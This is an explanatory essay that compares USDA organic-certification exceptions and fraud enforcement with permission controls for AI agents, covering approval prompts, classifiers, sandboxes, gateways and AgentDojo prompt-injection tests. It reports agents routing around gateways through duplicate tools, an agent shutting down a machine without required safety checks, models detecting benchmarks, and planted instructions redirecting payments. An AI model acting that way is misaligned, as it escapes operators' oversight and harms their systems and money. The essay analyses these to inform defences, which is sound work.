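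With re-review on change, the host detects a new version of a tool and suspends the tool until someone approves it. This lets security fixes through, but the reviewer has to stay alert. A reviewer of postmark-mcp would have approved a series of harmless updates before the one that added the single bad line. Automated trial runs don't depend on a reviewer's attention, and one that recorded outgoing email would probably have shown the extra recipient. But an attacker can write a tool that passes the trial by misbehaving only for certain inputs or on certain dates.

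Remote tools are again harder to check. The host can compare the tool's description with the approved one each time it connects, but the company running the tool can change the code without changing the description. For this reason, Anthropic's directory of remote tools relies on continuing review. Anthropic advises treating anything outside the directory as untrusted and trying it on fake data first.

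A permission with an expiry date ends even if nobody notices that circumstances have changed. According to Beyond Pesticides, the Board once added an expiry date to the entry for streptomycin, an antibiotic that fruit growers used against fire blight. Such an entry ends on its date unless someone acts to extend it, whichever motion the Board votes on at sunset.

Permissions for agents can last a much shorter time. Kodathala's system accepts tool calls only for a limited time after a message from a user whose identity it has verified. If the farm shop's owner goes home, the agent soon becomes unable to pay bills. It also can't finish legitimate jobs that run overnight unless the owner arranges a longer permission.

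Expiry limits how long a bad tool can operate, but not what it does in that time. A shop that renewed its permissions every morning could still have installed a compromised copy of LiteLLM at noon. A planted message can also arrive minutes after the owner's last instruction, while the permission is still valid. Kodathala's system would treat the resulting call as the owner's own and check it only against the limits on what the owner may do.

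An operator who discovers a bad tool should be able to cancel its permission before it expires. Anthropic gives each Claude Cowork session its own limited access token, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's other access. The organic rules have no equally quick way to remove an input. The Board prioritizes petitions about serious health or environmental concerns, but they still go through a subcommittee, a vote and rulemaking.

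## Case-by-case exceptions

A farmer who loses a field of onion seedlings to hail in July can't wait for USDA to amend a regulation, so organic rules allow exceptions in individual cases. An agent's host similarly pauses before a call and asks the user to approve or deny it. USDA's 2026 list of one kind of exception has six entries, while a programmer working with an agent may decide six requests in a few minutes.

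A case-by-case exception differs from a standing entry for something unusual. Under the eCFR text, food makers may not use potassium hydroxide to strip the skin from fruit and vegetables (lye peeling), except for peaches. Any peach canner can rely on that clause for as long as the entry stands. By contrast, the special permission that USDA gave a Wisconsin farm in February 2026 applied only to that farm, covered 135 dairy goats and ended three months later.

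The farm shop's allowlist likewise has a standing entry for refunds up to 50 dollars. If the owner approves one refund of 80 dollars, the next refund of that size should still need its own approval.

### Temporary variances

A temporary variance relaxes a rule about how farmers grow or handle organic food. The Administrator of the Agricultural Marketing Service may grant one for a natural disaster declared by the Secretary, for damage from weather, fire or "other business interruption", or for research, under the July 2026 text in eCFR's *National Organic Program*.

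USDA's *Temporary Variances* (2015) sets out the procedure. The farmer sends the certifier a written request with supporting documents. The certifier recommends granting or refusing it, gives reasons, and proposes a scope and duration. The National Organic Program then has ten business days to evaluate the recommendation before passing it to the Administrator, who has no deadline. USDA publishes the decision either way.

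After hail, USDA granted a Colorado grower a temporary variance to replant with non-organic onion seedlings for the 2023 season, provided they were untreated and not genetically modified, according to USDA's *Expired Temporary Variances*. Most variances concern grazing. Organic cattle must normally graze for at least 120 days a year and get at least 30% of their feed, measured as dry matter, from pasture. In July 2026, USDA lowered these minimums to 75 days and 10% for one Colorado dairy farm because of drought, according to USDA's *Current Temporary Variances* (2026).

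That farm can go on selling organic milk. Other variances restrict the producer more. The Wisconsin farm can't sell its 135 goats for organic slaughter or bring in more goats on the same terms. In 2012 a Pennsylvania farmer got permission for research that involved surgically making openings into the stomachs of three cows, but could not sell those cows' milk as organic.

A variance can also be broad. Organic farmers normally may not induce molting (making hens shed their feathers and pause laying). USDA lifted that ban for every organic laying operation in the country for one year from 27 March 2026. Several certifiers had asked for the change because of avian influenza, according to the certifier OEFFA (2026).

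Even a broad variance can't add a substance to the National List. USDA refused a Texas request to use an unlisted weedkiller and a California request to trace methane from cows with an unlisted gas. It also refused an Iowa study of injected vitamin A, even though it thought the research sounded valuable. A variance can, however, relax the conditions on a listed substance. Ohio State University got permission to use listed micronutrients on one numbered field without first proving a soil deficiency.

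USDA's lists show only 11 refusals since 2010, the latest in August 2017. Certifiers may talk farmers out of weak requests, so the low number doesn't prove that USDA approves too easily. But the entries aren't always accurate. The entry for a drought variance in Michigan limits it to a dairy in Petaluma, California, apparently because someone copied text from another entry. A certifier would recognise the mistake, but an agent's host would probably apply the wrong scope as written.

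Some approvals also come very late. USDA granted Vermont's variance for the 2025 grazing season on 18 December 2025. An operator can also excuse an agent's action afterwards, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed by then.

### Emergency treatments

Sometimes a government orders farmers in an area to treat their crops or animals with a substance that organic rules prohibit. Because the farmer has no choice, the rule in eCFR's *Inspection and Testing, Reporting, and Exclusion from Sale* lets the farm keep its certification. But the farmer can't sell crops the substance touched, treated animals, or products from those animals as organic, with two exceptions. Milk can be organic again 12 months after the last treatment, and a calf can be organic if its mother was not in the last third of pregnancy when she was treated.

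The certifier checks the facts but doesn't grant this exception. Oregon Tilth's *Emergency treatments for crops* tells farmers that the certifier asks for as much information as possible. In the August 2026 text, the regulation's definition of an emergency programme includes programmes that local agencies authorise, but the rule protecting certification mentions only federal and state ones. So a farmer whose county orders the spraying can't be sure of the same protection.

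An operator could likewise penalise the product but not the farm. Suppose the shop's owner lets the agent open a confidential file to solve an urgent problem. The agent could keep working, but the host would hold back anything the agent wrote in that session until the owner had checked it.

### Ingredients that are hard to find

Section 205.606 of the National List names ingredients that food makers may use in non-organic form, but a certifier must still decide each case. When reviewing a maker's organic plan, the certifier must find that no organic version of the ingredient is commercially available. The eCFR defines commercial availability by whether the maker can get the ingredient in a suitable form, quality or quantity, and doesn't mention price.

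The food can still carry an organic label, but at least 95% of its weight, excluding water and salt, must be organic. The maker also can't mix organic and non-organic forms of the same ingredient.

Food makers can use an unlisted synthetic substance only to control pests in their buildings. They must first try prevention, then traps and repellents, then listed substances. If all of those fail, the maker and the certifier can agree on an unlisted substance, how to apply it, and how to keep it away from the food.

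The EU's exception for scarce ingredients has a firmer time limit: with both renewals, a member state's permission lasts 18 months at most.

| Exception | Who decides | Evidence | How long | What the producer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US temporary variance | The Administrator, after a certifier or state programme makes a recommendation | Records of the disaster, interruption or research | A stated period, which the Administrator may extend | Often nothing, sometimes the organic sale of certain animals or milk |
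| US emergency treatment | The agency that orders the treatment | The official programme | Until the treatment ends, plus 12 months for milk | Organic sale of what the substance touched |
| US non-organic ingredient | The certifier, for listed ingredients only | Lack of a suitable organic form | While the organic form is unavailable | The right to call that ingredient organic |
| US unlisted pest control in a building | The food maker and the certifier together | Failure of the milder methods | No fixed period | Any use that would touch the food |
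| EU non-organic ingredient | A member state | Scarcity of the organic form | Up to 18 months | Certainty that the recipe can stay the same |

### Permission prompts

With a permission prompt, one person does the work of the certifier, the National Organic Program and the Administrator, usually in seconds and often with only the text of a command as evidence.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Its earlier figure was about 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting a task. Anthropic noticed people paying less attention to prompts within weeks of the product's launch.

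A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. People may also reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, not because it is unsafe. To find out whether people notice danger, someone has to show them a dangerous request.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The company then gave the same commands to its automated classifier. The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

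| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Shorter sessions would reduce fatigue, but they would solve only a small part of the problem because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh.

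The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own work. Anthropic also makes the classifier that did so well. But the gap is very large, and an independent survey gives little reason to think working programmers are much more careful.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files, running destructive commands and using the internet. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, which was not a significant difference.

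Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. People working on safety-critical systems were also less careful than others with six of the seven types.

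People who inspected diffs, which show the code line by line before and after a change, less often approved four of the more sensitive types of action without careful review. Having something concrete to check may help, which would also fit the high rejection rate for plans.

These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and the sample doesn't represent all programmers. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 responses, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

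### An automated reviewer

The classifier is itself a language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly.

It checks each call in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. In a test on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

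The second stage also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, and the full classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems, and says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

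Evidence from everyday use also favours the classifier, though less decisively. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. People who choose manual approval may do different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

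Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, found more gaps by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

### One thousand requests

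Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 harmless. The table applies the measured rates to each reviewer.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests stopped | Dangerous requests carried out | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, study average | 1.4 | 8.6 | Up to about 29 |
| Person, early in a session | 1.7 | 8.3 | Not measured |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 | Not measured |
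| Classifier, tester study | 8.9 | 1.1 | About 4 |
| Classifier, earlier version on the 52 real cases | 8.3 | 1.7 | About 4 |

The figure of 29 comes from real use, where people reject 3% of prompts. That would be 30 of the 1,000, and only one or two of those would be dangerous. Some of the others would be commands the user didn't want, so the number of mistaken refusals is probably lower than 29.

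A person who faced all 1,000 requests in one session would see most of them after the fiftieth prompt. If the dangerous requests were spread evenly, that person would stop about 0.6 dangerous requests rather than 1.4.

If a harmful action costs the farm shop 10,000 dollars and a wrongly blocked one costs 5, the average person's decisions would cost about 86,500 dollars and the classifier's about 11,000. Nearly all of each total comes from dangerous requests that were allowed.

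The estimate for the classifier combines an 89% success rate from one version with a false-alarm rate from an earlier one. The false-alarm rate also comes from ordinary calls, which may look less suspicious than the calls that normally trigger a prompt. But even if the classifier refused ten times as many harmless requests, about 40, the extra cost would be only $180. A refusal doesn't usually end the task, because the agent gets the reason and can try a safer method.

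### How exceptions become rules

Many prompts offer "don't ask again" as well as yes and no. By August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked it for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic. That figure includes people who did so only once, but a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. Many users also write broad allow-rules. As a result, a choice someone made to get through one busy afternoon can still be in force months later.

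If the farm shop's owner approves an 80-dollar refund and clicks "don't ask again", the host has to decide what the owner meant. The click could cover another refund to that customer, any refund of up to 80 dollars, or every refund. The owner was probably thinking only about the customer on the screen.

An automated reviewer can make the same mistake. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one.

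Exceptions to organic rules can also expand. During the 2013 drought, USDA reduced the minimum grazing period for one cattle company's unirrigated pasture four times in three months.

| Date of decision | Minimum days on pasture |
|---|---|
| Normal rule | 120 |
| 23 May | 90 |
| 18 June | 60 |
| 23 July | 30 |
| 21 August | 0 |

The company had also received drought variances in 2011 and 2012. The drought was severe, so each decision may have been reasonable, but together they removed the minimum completely. This is at least easy to see in the records, because each variance has a date, a reason and an end, and the rule for everyone else stayed at 120 days. Only 20% of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would struggle to reconstruct how their own exceptions grew.

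### Keeping exceptions narrow

The narrowest approval covers one call with exactly the arguments the owner saw, and it expires once the host has carried out the call. If the agent changes the refund from 80 dollars to 90, it has to ask again. This prevents an exception from applying to other calls, but it produces the most prompts, and the testers' results suggest that people would soon stop reading them. Single-use approval works best for rare, serious actions.

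An exception with an expiry date reduces the number of prompts. The owner could let the agent issue refunds of up to 80 dollars until closing time while the shop deals with a bad batch of eggs. As with payments, the exception also needs a limit on the total. Renewals need a limit too, or a daily exception can last all year. The EU's rule for scarce ingredients limits renewals, while the American rule lets the Administrator extend a variance as often as necessary.

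A stated reason helps if someone checks it against a fixed set of acceptable reasons. In 2014 USDA turned down two Virginia growers partly because their reasons weren't among those the regulation allows. With agents, it also matters who writes the reason, because an agent that has read a planted message may give a very convincing explanation. This is why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. The host should instead get the reason from the user or from a record such as the customer's complaint.

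The value of a second approver depends on how the host combines the two answers. In Anthropic's study, the classifier alone stopped 937 dangerous commands. If either the tester or the classifier could have refused a command, they would have stopped 943. If the tester could have overruled the classifier and had made the same choices, they would have stopped 137. A second approver who can overrule refusals can therefore undo most of the protection that the first provides.

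People might be more careful if they saw only the requests that a classifier had already blocked, which would be about 13 in the 1,000-request example. Anthropic does something like this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The person should then see a warning and the classifier's reason, since the command alone was not enough for most testers.

Some exceptions should be impossible to grant. USDA won't consider a variance for sewage sludge, genetic engineering or non-organic feed for organic livestock, even in a severe drought. Refusing a whole category blocks some good requests, such as the vitamin study, but nobody has to judge a persuasive request under pressure. Anthropic's classifier similarly blocks some actions whatever the user says, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users can still switch to another mode or run the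 command themselves.

An early version of Claude Cowork went further and confined the agent so that no part of the system could grant an exception. Anthropic chose this because many of the product's users aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge a shell command. The farm shop's owner is in a similar position and would do better with a fixed limit on refunds than with an approval prompt full of code.

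## Checking that the list is obeyed

A 50-dollar limit on refunds protects the farm shop only if something compares each refund with the limit. The agent's host can do that before the refund goes through. Organic certifiers can't watch every field, so they mostly look for violations that have already happened.

### Plans and inspections

A certifier starts from the farm's written plan. Under eCFR's *Subpart E—Certification*, current to August 2026, the farmer must update the plan every year and report any departures from it. The farmer must also keep records for at least five years and tell the certifier immediately if a prohibited substance reaches the farm, even if it drifted from a neighbour's field.

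An inspector visits at least once each calendar year and checks that the plan matches what the farm does. The inspector also does a mass-balance audit, which compares the organic goods that came in with those that went out. For example, a mill that bought 100 tonnes of organic wheat can't have sold 150 tonnes of organic flour. The inspector also traces products back to the last certified business that handled them.

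Farmers usually know when the inspector is coming. Certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5% of their operations each year, and they can't certify a farm in a place where such visits are impossible. If a certifier picked that 5% at random, a farm's chance of at least one surprise visit in seven years would be

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. A certifier can improve on this by picking the farms that look most suspicious.

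### Residue tests

Certifiers must also test samples from at least 5% of their operations each year, at their own expense, according to the eCFR. A certifier with fewer than thirty operations must test at least one. The samples can be soil, water, seeds, plant tissue or the finished product. Tests that a certifier orders because of a specific suspicion count towards the 5%.

A farmer can't sell a product as organic if it contains a prohibited substance at more than 5% of the Environmental Protection Agency's tolerance, the most residue the agency allows on ordinary food. If the tolerance is 2 parts per million, the organic limit is 0.1 parts per million. When the residue of a prohibited pesticide is below 0.01 parts per million, USDA tells certifiers that the product may be sold as organic but that they should find out why the residue is there.

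The limits apply to the product, not to what the farmer did. A farmer who deliberately sprays a banned weedkiller has broken the rules even if the laboratory finds almost none of it. A crop may also be over the limit only because a neighbour sprayed on a windy day. Pesticide tests aren't designed to find synthetic fertiliser.

### What the inspections missed

Randy Constant, who farmed and traded grain in Missouri, ran the largest known organic fraud in American history. From 2010 to 2017 he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, over 90% of it falsely marketed as organic, according to the Department of Justice's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019). He told customers that the grain came from certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri. Some of it came from other growers, some was a mixture, and some came from certified fields sprayed with unauthorised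 chemicals. Most of it became animal feed, so other farmers unknowingly sold non-organic meat as organic.

Constant's accomplice John Burton often sprayed Constant's fields with chemicals and fertilisers that he knew organic rules didn't allow, according to the Department of Justice's *Missouri Man Sentenced to Nearly Two Years in Prison* (2019). Farming Portal's *The Great Organic-Food Fraud*, a reprint of a *New Yorker* article by Ian Parker, reports that at least once, a farmer working with Constant left the edges of a sprayed field untreated. To a neighbour or a hurried inspector, the field would have looked as weedy as an organic one.

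Dividing Constant's 2016 organic corn sales by the acreage would have exposed the fraud, because the result was about 1,300 bushels an acre, roughly ten times any plausible yield. But an organic certificate stays valid however much is sold under it, and it didn't have to state how many acres it covered. Each buyer saw a valid certificate, and nobody compared total sales with the land. The farm shop's ceiling on each payment has the same weakness unless there is also a limit on the total.

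Small samples are a less convincing explanation. A grain trader told Parker that inspectors look at three of his or her thousands of transactions each year. If nine in ten of Constant's transactions were false, as nine in ten bushels were, a random three would have included at least one false sale 99.9% of the time. The difficulty was recognising a false sale, because its paperwork looked much like that of a genuine one.

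One buyer, the Clarkson Grain Company, did recognise it. In 2001, before the period covered by the prosecution, Clarkson tested every delivery for genetic modification, which organic rules prohibit. Soybeans from Constant's company failed, and Clarkson turned the trucks away. They kept coming for about a week and then stopped. An employee guessed that Constant had found a buyer who didn't test.

The Organic Trade Association objected to the article's account of weak oversight, citing surprise inspections and the required residue tests. But a certifier that does only the minimum required testing leaves up to 95% of its operations untested in a given year.

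### Tighter rules since 2024

Constant made many of the sales through a brokerage. At the time, many brokers and traders could handle organic grain without certification, so no certifier inspected them. The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which USDA (2023) implemented on 19 March 2024, required many of these businesses to be certified. It also introduced requirements for mass-balance audits, tracing and a minimum number of unannounced inspections. USDA says the rule's tracing and verification practices would have helped to stop Constant earlier. That seems likely for the corn, since the yields were impossible, but an inspector can only compare harvests with recorded sales.

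The rule also requires an electronic import certificate for every organic shipment entering the United States. USDA had learned in 2017 that three shipments of corn and soybeans, of 36 to 46 million pounds each, were fraudulent. By then, about 21 million pounds of one shipment had already been distributed, mostly to organic farmers as feed.

USDA now matches more than 3,500 import certificates a week against customs data. From January to June 2026, USDA and the customs service blocked more than 417 metric tons of goods, worth over $8.3 million, according to a USDA newsletter reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026). That weight is less than 3% of the smallest of the three shipments from 2017. The total for blocked goods can't show whether large frauds have become rarer or the checks are missing them.

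Stopping a shipment at the port protects American buyers before they pay. It still comes months after someone abroad sprayed the crop.

### Complete mediation

An agent's operator can check much earlier, before a call runs. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized, even when the access seems routine.

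Reusing old permission decisions risks violating complete mediation. If the farm shop's owner withdraws permission for refunds at noon, a host that saved its decision from the morning will keep paying them. Complete mediation also has to cover system startup and recovery from faults. Anthropic has fixed three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented to anything.

Checking each call takes little time. In tests, the gateway that Kodathala built took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, while the language models took more than a second to respond. It is harder to make sure that every call goes through a check and that the check has the information it needs.

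### Where the check sits

| Place | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The program that runs the model | The tool, its arguments and the user's request | What a command does once it has started |
| The operating system's sandbox | Files and connections that a command opens, including through other programs it starts | Why the user wanted the command, and any tool that runs outside the sandbox |
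| A network proxy | The destination, and the contents of any request it can read | Changes to files on the agent's own machine |
| A separate gateway | The tool, its arguments and, if users sign their messages, who asked | Calls through tools that don't use the gateway |

The program that runs the model has the most context. It has the owner's request for one refund to one customer, which isn't available to an operating system. But the program often runs on the same machine as code that the agent writes, and that code may be able to interfere with the check.

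A sandbox works at a lower level. The one in Claude Code limits access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that each limit depends on the other, because an agent with free network access could send out any secret it found, and one with free file access could get around the network limit. These limits also apply to any programs that a command starts, which a rule about the command's name would miss.

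Two companies could both report that they sandbox their agents and still have very different protection. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the tools for editing files, the servers that supply extra tools, or hooks. To cover everything, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar wrapper.

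A network proxy is an intermediary that outgoing traffic must pass through. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy handles every upload of code. It checks that the upload goes to the approved branch of the project, then attaches the real credential, which the agent never holds. A proxy that checks only the destination address is much weaker, as Anthropic found when it learned that stolen files could be sent to an approved address.

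A separate gateway moves the decision to a different machine. Kodathala keeps the policy, the users' keys and the passwords there, so an agent can't read or rewrite its own rules. Planted text can still fool the model but can't loosen those rules.

### A second tool for the same job

Suppose the farm shop sends refunds through a gateway that blocks anything over 50 dollars, but the agent also has a web browser logged in to the payment company's site. The agent can issue a 500-dollar refund there, and the gateway will neither block nor record it.

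Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent programs and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools, without calling the gateway. Clarkson's testing had the same limitation, since it protected Clarkson but not the buyers who didn't test.

Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. An operator can scan the agent's settings and refuse to start it if any of its tools overlap with the gateway's. The operator can also put the agent on a closed network whose only way out is the gateway, with no access to the machine's files. Finally, the operator can store passwords only on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses the gateway can't log in to anything.

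For the shop, that means logging the browser out of the payment site. Logging out wouldn't protect anything the agent can damage without a password, such as local copies of the orders, so the closed network is still useful.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft uses several of these checks together in Azure SRE Agent. Two of its engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, described the design in an August 2026 article, after the company had run it for a year. Microsoft originally ran the agent's code, tools, credentials and policy checks on one machine. It separated them after ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved, showed that the agent could reach things it shouldn't.

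Suppose an engineer asks the agent why a website is slow. The request meets four layers of control:

1. The engineer's role determines which tools, stored notes and systems the agent can use for this request. The agent can end up with less authority than the engineer but never more.
2. The agent's commands run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent can do as it likes inside, but the policy checks are elsewhere.
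3. If a command has to log in to a server, it gets a placeholder instead of a password. A proxy outside the microVM swaps the placeholder for a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination.
4. Reading the server's logs needs no approval. If the agent decides to restart the server, it has to wait for a person, and it can't delete anything.

Microsoft wants to relax the last layer and is building a separate guard that would score each change by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is, and let low-risk changes through. The other layers can't assess changes this way. In one early case, the agent shut down a machine even though some of the safety checks it was supposed to make first had become unavailable. The agent was allowed to use that command, so no sandbox or proxy would have blocked it.

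The article gives no figures for how often each layer stops something, and it describes some gaps. Microsoft has since closed one that let the agent perform a blocked action through a different channel. Another let a server that supplied tools expand what those tools did after Microsoft had approved the server.

Coverage also depends on settings. Microsoft's *Network Requirements* warns that a customer who routes the agent's traffic through its own network captures only what comes from the sandbox. Several built-in tools and connectors run elsewhere in the system and use Microsoft's addresses, so a customer who monitors only its own network would see some of the agent's calls and might assume it was seeing them all. The article describes outgoing connections as blocked by default, but an undated page of Microsoft's documentation lists "Unrestricted" as the default network mode, so customers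 may want to check which applies.

### What isolation hides

Isolation cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but in Claude Cowork, which originally ran in a full virtual machine, it prevented customers' security teams from seeing what the agent was doing. Many companies install security software that monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour, and this software couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

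Misuse of a permitted tool can also look normal in the logs. If planted text steers an agent into sending data out through such a tool, the log records a successful, authorised call that looks as ordinary as one of Constant's sales.

An operator can make a log hard to alter. In Kodathala's gateway, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the operator should keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else. Even an intact log leaves out any calls that didn't go through the gateway.

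### Substances, farmers and agents

Most of the National List's conditions can be short because they describe substances, which can't try to evade controls. If a certifier locks copper sulfate in a shed, it stays there, and a soil test gives the same result whether or not it was announced. Inspections exist because farmers can read the rules, guess when the inspector will come and decide that cheating is worthwhile.

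Punishment can change that decision. Let q be the chance that someone detects a fraud, L the cost of punishment and G the gain. A farmer who weighs the odds will stay honest if

q × L > G

If a fraud would earn $1 million and the chance of detection is one in five, the punishment has to cost more than $5 million to deter it. Constant was sentenced to more than ten years in prison and had to forfeit over $120 million. But the chance of detection may be low. Prosecutors uncovered another grain fraud, by the Minnesota farmer James Wolf, only because the company that sold him ordinary grain went through a consolidation, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota farmer gets prison time for organic grain fraud scheme* (2023).

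This reasoning works poorly for agents. The operator can switch an agent off or sue its supplier, but there is no good reason to expect that prospect to restrain the agent in the middle of a task. If a stranger is steering the agent through a planted message, it is the stranger who weighs the odds of being caught, and the operator may never identify them. Enforcement after the fact therefore does less to prevent harm by agents than by farmers, so operators have to rely more on checks that run before a tool call.

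An agent also doesn't need a motive to cheat. It may treat a refused call as an obstacle and try another way to finish the job. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. Microsoft notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls while handling one problem and may have three tools that produce the same effect. A more capable model could therefore need fewer corrections but be harder to confine.

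Testing an agent in advance has some of the weaknesses of an announced inspection. Anthropic has seen a Claude model work out which benchmark it was taking. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so the calls it makes there still need checking, even after a good test result.

A limit is safest close to the harm, where the different routes to it meet. If the farm shop's agent has its own bank account with a small balance, the owner doesn't have to think of every way the agent might make a payment.

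## What default-deny lists gain and cost in tests

If the farm shop's owner made the agent refuse every call, it would be perfectly safe but do no work. Researchers who test permission lists therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and the task completion rate, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes.

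### AgentDojo and its tool filter

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that gives an agent 97 tasks in a simulated world, such as paying a bill or summarising a chat channel. There are 16 tasks in banking, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel booking and 40 in an office workspace with email, a calendar and files. To test security, the benchmark hides an attacker's instruction in the data that the agent's tools return. Each task runs once with each attack for its setting, which makes 949 cases. The benchmark checks whether the agent finished the task and whether the attack worked.

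One of AgentDojo's original defences is a tool filter, which applies default deny with a new allowlist for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the task needs, and the agent gets only those.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, explain that the filter can fail because it ignores a tool's arguments, so it has to allow the tool completely or not at all. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the list must include the payment tool, and an attacker can steal money with that tool alone.

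The filter still stops many attacks. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, ran all of AgentDojo five times with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The tool filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.2% to 4.2%. Task completion fell from 79.0% to 72.4% when there was no attack, but rose from 56.9% to 63.5% under attack, probably because an agent that can't carry out the planted instruction is more likely to continue with its original task.

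The loss can be much larger. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested the filter on the banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that anyone can download. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 11.8%, but task completion also fell, from 79.2% to 58.3%, because the filter removed tools the tasks needed.

### When the list is nearly perfect

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) allowed only the functions used in AgentDojo's reference solution for each task, so there was no need to guess which tools a task required.

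To enforce the list, Alhindi ran the agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Computer-checked mathematical proofs support seL4's security guarantees for certain configurations, but not for the one in Alhindi's prototype. A program on seL4 can do only what it holds a "capability" for, meaning a permission it can't forge. The agent used GPT-4o mini and attempted the banking and Slack tasks three times each.

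| | Agent held every function | Agent held only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

Neither fall in completion was statistically significant, but 37 different tasks were too few to rule out a real fall of ten points. Part of the fall may come from the set-up. The model still saw descriptions of every function, and a task could fail when the model tried to use one that the kernel refused. Hiding those functions, as the tool filter does, might help.

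All 52 successful attacks used only functions that the user's task needed. About half called the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient. Even a perfect list of functions can't stop this, because it doesn't restrict who gets paid.

The 7% also depends on a fairly weak model, which didn't always make every call an attack needed. So Alhindi replaced the model with a script that always did. When the script was allowed to call every function, it succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. When it was allowed to call only the task's functions, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks and the other 67 (27%) succeeded.

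Dividing a job among several agents makes each agent's list shorter, but planted text can pass from one agent to the next. Alhindi built an accounts team of five agents. Only one could read suppliers' email, and it had no access to the bank. Each agent satisfied Meta's Rule of Two when checked alone. The test email contained a genuine invoice and a planted note asking for a change to the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the agent changed the account.

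Alhindi fixed this by replacing the email agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the note reached no one. This works for invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields, but an agent that answers complaints for a farm shop has to read them.

### Conditions on arguments

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, denies tool calls by default. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool and can set conditions on its arguments. The farm shop could allow payments when the recipient is the feed mill's account and the amount is no more than 2,000 dollars. The host checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and refuses any call that matches neither.

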